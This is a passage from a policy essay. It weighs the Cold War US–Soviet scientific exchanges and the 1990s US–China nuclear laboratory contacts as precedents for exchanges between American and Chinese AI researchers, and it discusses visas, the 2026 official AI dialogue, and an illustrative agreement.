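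It did find that Moscow was giving intelligence assignments to some of its exchange visitors. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel to the Panel on Scientific Communication* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) listed the abuses that had come to light. Some visitors had strayed from their agreed subjects or evaded travel limits, and a few had clearly broken the law, for example by trying to examine secure containers. Intelligence officers also regarded spending too long in the library as suspicious, though the subpanel remarked that most American researchers would look suspicious on their own campuses by that standard.

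According to the subpanel's figures, the exchanges committee also intervened lightly. It formally reviewed only about 7 percent of the programmes it screened and found a significant risk of technology transfer in about a third of those, or roughly one programme in 40. The government usually asked for a change of programme or itinerary and let the visit go ahead. Tsypkin blamed lax officials, writing that in the 1970s the State Department gave a visa to almost any Soviet who asked, and that agencies often failed to supply visitors' details in time for a proper review. The low rate of objections is therefore weak evidence that the visits were safe.

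The panel acknowledged that harm was hard to prove. An analyst would have to show that the Soviets sought a piece of information, obtained it, used it in their own technology, and improved a weapon as a result. There was plenty of evidence that they sought information, but only fragments of evidence that it improved their weapons. An intelligence review released by the CIA describes the loss of security from all sources as "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable". Intelligence agencies had also paid less attention to open science than to larger leaks. The panel's finding of no specific damage is therefore far from proof that there was none.

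The National Academy of Sciences ran one of the exchanges, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. But the 1985 government report, which was meant to raise the alarm, also attributed only a small share of Moscow's most valued acquisitions to academic collectors. Although written with opposite motives, the two accounts agree that the exchanges mattered much less than espionage and illegal trade, though neither establishes how much they mattered in absolute terms.

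The panel took know-how seriously, and Alexander had written his report to inform its work. The panel worried most about long visits in which foreign scientists learned techniques by taking part in research. The National Academies also reported that intelligence officials saw a growing Soviet effort to learn about new technologies at universities.

The panel recommended restricting university research only if it involved a technology that met four conditions:

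- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources had equally secure controls.

If research met all four criteria but did not justify secrecy, the government could bar citizens of certain countries from projects it funded while leaving lectures and campuses open to them. The panel thought this might apply to some work on integrated circuits.

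### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

In September 1985, the same month as the report on Soviet acquisitions, President Reagan adopted much of the panel's reasoning in NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The products of such research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required controls on the results of federally funded university research, the government was to classify those results.

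The directive exempted restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned soon afterwards that the directive and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole. The policy also applied to information rather than people, so the government could let an American publish a result but refuse a visa to a Soviet scientist who wanted to discuss it.

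More recent laws restrict whom American researchers may work with. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, reports that a 2025 defence law bars the Defense Department from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with listed foreign institutions. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes American research as open, but calls for a ban on fundamental research funding to "high-risk entities", including companies the government has listed as Chinese military companies.

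### The case for a bridge

The first Soviet students to arrive under the 1958 agreement included a group at Columbia University. One was Oleg Kalugin, a 24-year-old journalism student whom the New York Times profiled as "A Popular Russian". The newspaper reported that his professors and Soviet educational authorities had chosen him. Kalugin later admitted in *My 32 years in intelligence* that he had really come for the KGB, where he eventually became a general. Aleksandr Yakovlev, another member of the group, became one of Gorbachev's closest advisers in the 1980s and a leading architect of glasnost, the policy of greater openness.

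Yale Richmond, a retired American diplomat who had worked on the exchanges, saw people like Yakovlev as evidence that the exchanges had helped change the Soviet Union. He argued that three decades of visits let influential Soviets compare their own country with the West, and that what they saw contributed to Gorbachev's reforms and the end of the Cold War. Dulles had hoped for something close to this in 1956.

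It is difficult to know how much Columbia changed Yakovlev. He later spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, which gave him much longer to observe a Western democracy. A list of reformers who had been abroad leaves out the travellers who came home with their opinions unchanged and the reformers who never went. A better test would compare exchange participants with similar people who stayed at home, but Soviet officials chose the travellers partly for their political reliability, so even that comparison would be biased.

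Yakovlev's example is even weaker evidence about scientists, since he did not go to Columbia to work in a laboratory. If contact with Americans did change Soviet opinion, other parts of the programme may have changed it more. Byrnes, in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, reports that 2.7 million people visited the American exhibition in Moscow in 1959. The State Department thought exhibitions offered a greater immediate political benefit than anything else in the agreements.

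The benefit to the United States is easier to see. American graduate students who lived in Moscow or Leningrad became specialists on the Soviet Union, and Inman said in 1983 that the exchanges were important in supplying such people to intelligence agencies and the diplomatic service. Even Tsypkin wanted this to continue. The same visit could both improve one country's understanding of the other and serve its intelligence agencies.

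Byrnes doubted that the exchanges improved relations between the governments. The number of participants followed political changes by about two years, so he concluded that the exchanges had "reflected rather than directly affected" those changes. His evidence counts against the idea that more visits would quickly improve relations. Richmond could still be right, because he was describing a slow change in individuals that annual totals would not reveal. Byrnes himself thought that by the mid-1970s the exchanges might be starting to influence politics.

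He also warned in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that the exchanges might lead Americans to accept a "primitive system of barter" as permanent. In 1975, IREX was already urging young scholars to put up with poor placements and limited access to archives for the sake of the wider benefits.

### Pugwash, Dartmouth and CISAC

People who praise Cold War scientific contact are often thinking of meetings that were not part of the 1958 programme. The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discussed nuclear weapons and disarmament, began in July 1957, six months before Lacy and Zarubin signed their agreement. Twenty-two men from ten countries, including China, attended the first one at Cyrus Eaton's summer home in Nova Scotia. The Dartmouth conferences began in 1960 with money from the Ford Foundation. Each brought together 30 to 50 prominent Soviets and Americans, only a few of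 them scientists, for about a week.

Byrnes thought these private meetings had probably been much more influential than the citizens' and Quaker exchanges that shared their aims. Pugwash participants came to trust each other, and many took their views to their political leaders. He believed the contacts had helped Sakharov and other eminent Soviet scientists see the need for a freer flow of information.

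Even so, the participants could not escape their governments' disputes. At a Pugwash meeting in Vermont in 1961, Soviet scientists were proposing complete disarmament when their country tested the largest bomb ever built, and the conference almost collapsed. Only about 1,000 scientists attended Pugwash meetings between 1957 and 1974, and few of them were young.

The arms-control talks between the two academies in the 1980s are harder to separate from the exchanges. The American participants, members of the academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), met to discuss weapons policy rather than to do research. But the academies had been exchanging scientists for two decades, so their presidents already had a working relationship when they agreed to begin the talks.

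## What does the precedent offer US and Chinese AI scientists?

American and Chinese AI experts already hold private talks that resemble the academies' arms-control meetings, and in 2026 their governments opened an official dialogue. Neither is an exchange programme, so a Chinese researcher who wants to spend a month in an American laboratory has to travel under ordinary visa rules. Both governments have made such visits harder since 2020.

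### Travel and joint research

The main American restriction is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020 and President Biden left in force. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The US government has not published a list of these institutions, so applicants cannot be sure whether the rule covers them. The proclamation excludes people because of where they have studied or worked, whereas the Cold War exchanges committee judged proposed visits one at a time.

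American policy has also been erratic. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or studying in critical fields. By August, Trump was saying he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The Institute of International Education counted about 266,000 in the 2024–25 academic year, down from 372,000 five years earlier, although the pandemic accounts for part of the decline.

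China discourages travel in the other direction. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the US government would arrest one and use the case as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, were required to hand in their passports.

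The US–China Science and Technology Agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979, does little to help contact between AI scientists. In December 2024, the two governments extended it for five years in a narrower form. It now covers only cooperation between government agencies on basic research, and it excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category in which Washington includes AI.

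The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, introduced a rule for 2026 restricting submissions from institutions under US sanctions, then reversed it after Chinese scientific organisations objected. Those organisations had leverage that Soviet scientists never had over American meetings, because Chinese authors write a large share of the papers at NeurIPS.

### The official dialogue

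The two governments held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but the officials did not meet again. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors.

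The next discussion took place in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The mechanism gives the talks a regular setting and senior attention, but it also ties them to a tariff dispute, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

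Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Chinese State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments also promised a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the State Council wrote "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage mentions researcher visits or joint research.

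*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary on the agenda by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), cites a Chinese source close to the negotiations who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides had left specific issues for November. The commentary suggests that the negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then settle which incidents each government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one fails to report.

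American officials gave different impressions of how far the talks had got. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", terms that Lacy might also have used for the 1958 exchanges. The same day, Rubio told reporters that the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, as IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

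The November round does not seem to have taken place, at least in public. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no session of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the summit, his administration tightened controls on exports of AI chips to China.

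On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met privately, or they may be waiting for the G20 summit in Miami that month. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects the presidents to meet there for the fourth time in a year.

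### The private dialogues

Track-two talks have been steadier. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of them at think tanks and universities. In one of the longest-running, which began in 2019, participants from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy discuss AI and national security. They have published an agreed glossary of terms. On 23 November, Brookings also held a public discussion of the official dialogue and the incident channel, announced in *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

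These meetings descend from Pugwash and CISAC rather than from the 1958 agreement. Participants can explain how their governments think and try out ideas that officials cannot yet endorse, but they do not work in each other's laboratories.

### Who cites the Cold War?

People who argue for contact between American and Chinese AI experts often refer to the Cold War, but they rarely name the 1958 agreement. The economist Stephen Roach cites US–Soviet cooperation in space. Writers at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomacy and military restraint, cite the channels that Washington and Moscow kept open early in the Cold War.

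Both examples show that bitter rivals can cooperate or talk, but they support different policies. The space programme was a joint project between government agencies and depended on détente. Its best-known result was the docking of an American and a Soviet spacecraft in 1975. Open channels between governments are a precedent for the incident channel. Neither example helps much in deciding whether a Chinese doctoral student should work on AI in California.

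In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, says that talking to Chinese officials is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She adds that a country which cuts itself off cannot understand the other's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chu does not mention the US–Soviet exchanges, but Coriden defended exchange visits in the 1950s on similar grounds. The argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese security officials a reason to keep their experts at home.

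### What a comparable agreement might contain

A programme for AI researchers could be modelled on the 1958 agreement and the 1959 agreement between the academies. The right-hand column of this table illustrates such a programme. Neither government has proposed it, and its numbers are invented.

| Provision | Cold War practice | Illustrative AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Equal numbers of visits and months | Each year, 20 visits of one month and five of six months in each direction |
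| Topics | Lists of subjects, which either side could refuse | Testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents, keeping AI agents under human control |
| Institutions | Visitors named the places they hoped to see | An appendix lists universities and government testing bodies; companies may volunteer |
| Visas | At least three months' notice for longer visits | The host government decides within 45 days of a complete application |
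| Screening | Officials weighed what each side would gain | Officials review the visitor, the project, and any access to unpublished code or models |
| Renewal | About every two years | Every two years, with visits already under way allowed to finish if the agreement lapses |

The US and China would find it hard to agree on the list of institutions. In 2025, the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a prominent non-profit laboratory, and Zhipu, a company that develops large models, to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in the United States as an export to China. Published research is exempt, so a visit could be lawful if the hosts showed only work they intended to publish.

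Visas might be easier, because Proclamation 10043 has an exception for people whose entry would be in the national interest. The administration could therefore admit agreed visitors without repealing it. A deadline for issuing visas would matter as much as permission, because visitors can't use a visa that arrives after their project has ended.

Each government would also want a say in the screening. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views aisafetychina summarises, supports reciprocal exchanges on incident reporting and methods of testing models. But she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict scientific exchange and the movement of talent. Both objections would probably apply to an American list of forbidden topics with no Chinese equivalent.

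### Testing the comparison

Unlike Soviet scientists in 1958, Chinese researchers are already in the United States in large numbers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2022 and classified the top fifth as top-tier. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The Soviet university exchange brought roughly 70 people a year. A quota of 25 visitors would add almost nothing to the number of Chinese researchers already in the country, and a quota that replaced ordinary visas would seriously harm American AI research.

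An agreement could still usefully add to existing contact. Most Chinese scientists in American laboratories moved there to study or work, and many stay. They do not give Americans contact with the people who build and test models in China. Few Americans work in Chinese laboratories, so a matched programme might do more for American knowledge of China than for Chinese knowledge of America. American specialists on Russia wanted the 1958 agreement for much the same reason.

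Companies are a bigger obstacle. The Soviet Academy of Sciences could open its own institutes to visitors, but the most advanced AI systems belong to private firms that guard their methods from each other and from foreign governments. An exchange between universities would miss much of what those firms know. Washington cannot easily order a company to receive a Chinese visitor, just as Handler could not make American scientists take part. The illustrative agreement therefore starts with government testing bodies, which have some access to the companies' models. But these bodies would need the companies' consent to share what they learned, and the companies might then become less willing to cooperate with their own governments.

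Much AI knowledge also crosses the Pacific without anybody travelling, because researchers post papers online and several Chinese developers let anyone download their models. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released its R1 model with a paper describing how it had trained the model to reason. But the argument about know-how applies to AI scientists as it did to Soviet engineers. If an exchange is worthwhile because visitors learn things they cannot find in papers, a government may want to protect some of those things.

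Restricting the exchange to safety would reduce this problem but not remove it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products. Safety tests can be sensitive too. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and their techniques might help an attacker.

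Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests starting with narrow subjects where both countries clearly share the risk. According to aisafetychina, her examples include technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises simulating a crisis, and agreed terminology. She also worries that one government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Crisis exercises and terminology reveal little about how to build a better model. Evaluation is more useful to visiting scientists but needs closer screening, so it would be the hardest of her topics to negotiate.

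American officials in the 1950s assumed that the Soviets had more to learn. With AI, the balance is more even. American companies make the strongest public models, but Chinese researchers publish much good work, and their experience of building models with fewer advanced chips would interest Americans. This makes equal exchange easier to justify, but it also means Beijing has more knowledge to lose. A Chinese official in 2026 may have the same fears about a visiting American that Weeks had about Soviet engineers.

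Finally, the US and Chinese governments both restrict travel now, and neither may be ready for an agreement. The US and Soviet governments also restricted travel in 1958, but they still signed an agreement, which cautious Soviet officials could cite to justify contact with Americans. A new agreement might help administrators at Chinese universities in the same way if they are unsure whether Beijing wants their staff to meet Americans. It would not help much if Beijing objects to the visits themselves.

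### The nuclear scientists

Contact between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists is a closer precedent than Lacy–Zarubin. It involved the same two countries, and the scientists had knowledge that both governments considered extremely dangerous. In 1988, CISAC began meeting regularly with a group of Chinese scientists to discuss arms control, using the format it had developed with the Soviet academy.

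In the mid-1990s, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began a more practical programme of technical exchanges with their Chinese counterparts. They worked on subjects such as verifying arms-control agreements and tracking nuclear material to prevent theft. In Beijing in 1998, the two sides demonstrated equipment for protecting and accounting for such material. The programme was close to what advocates of an AI safety exchange want, because experts from rival countries worked together on a shared danger while keeping their weapons designs secret.

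It ended within about a year, amid accusations of espionage. In May 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads. American intelligence agencies had been more cautious that April. They concluded that Chinese spies had obtained classified information that probably helped China's weapons programme. But China had also learned from conferences, publications, contact with foreign scientists and its own research, and the agencies could not say how much each had contributed. The Corson panel had the same difficulty with the Soviet Union in 1982.

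Two scientists who had worked at Los Alamos were prosecuted in this period, but only one was convicted of passing secrets to China. Peter Lee, a physicist, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing classified information about laser fusion to his hosts during a visit to Beijing in 1985, a decade before the laboratory programme began. Wen Ho Lee became the main suspect in the theft of a warhead design, but prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty in September 2000 to one count of mishandling defence information. The judge apologised to him for his treatment. Some Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to take jobs at the laboratories.

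The risk to people like Wen Ho Lee would be greater in AI than it was in the Soviet exchanges, because so many researchers in American laboratories were born in China. An exchange that ended in a spy scandal could put these researchers under suspicion even if they had never taken part in the exchange. Careful screening and written records of what each visitor saw would offer some protection, since investigators could check an accusation against the records.

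The arms control talks continued after the scandal. In 2008, CISAC and its Chinese counterpart published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in English and Chinese. Brookings and Tsinghua later produced a similar glossary for AI. The weapons laboratories' joint work, which had required scientists to enter each other's institutions and handle equipment together, did not recover in the same way.
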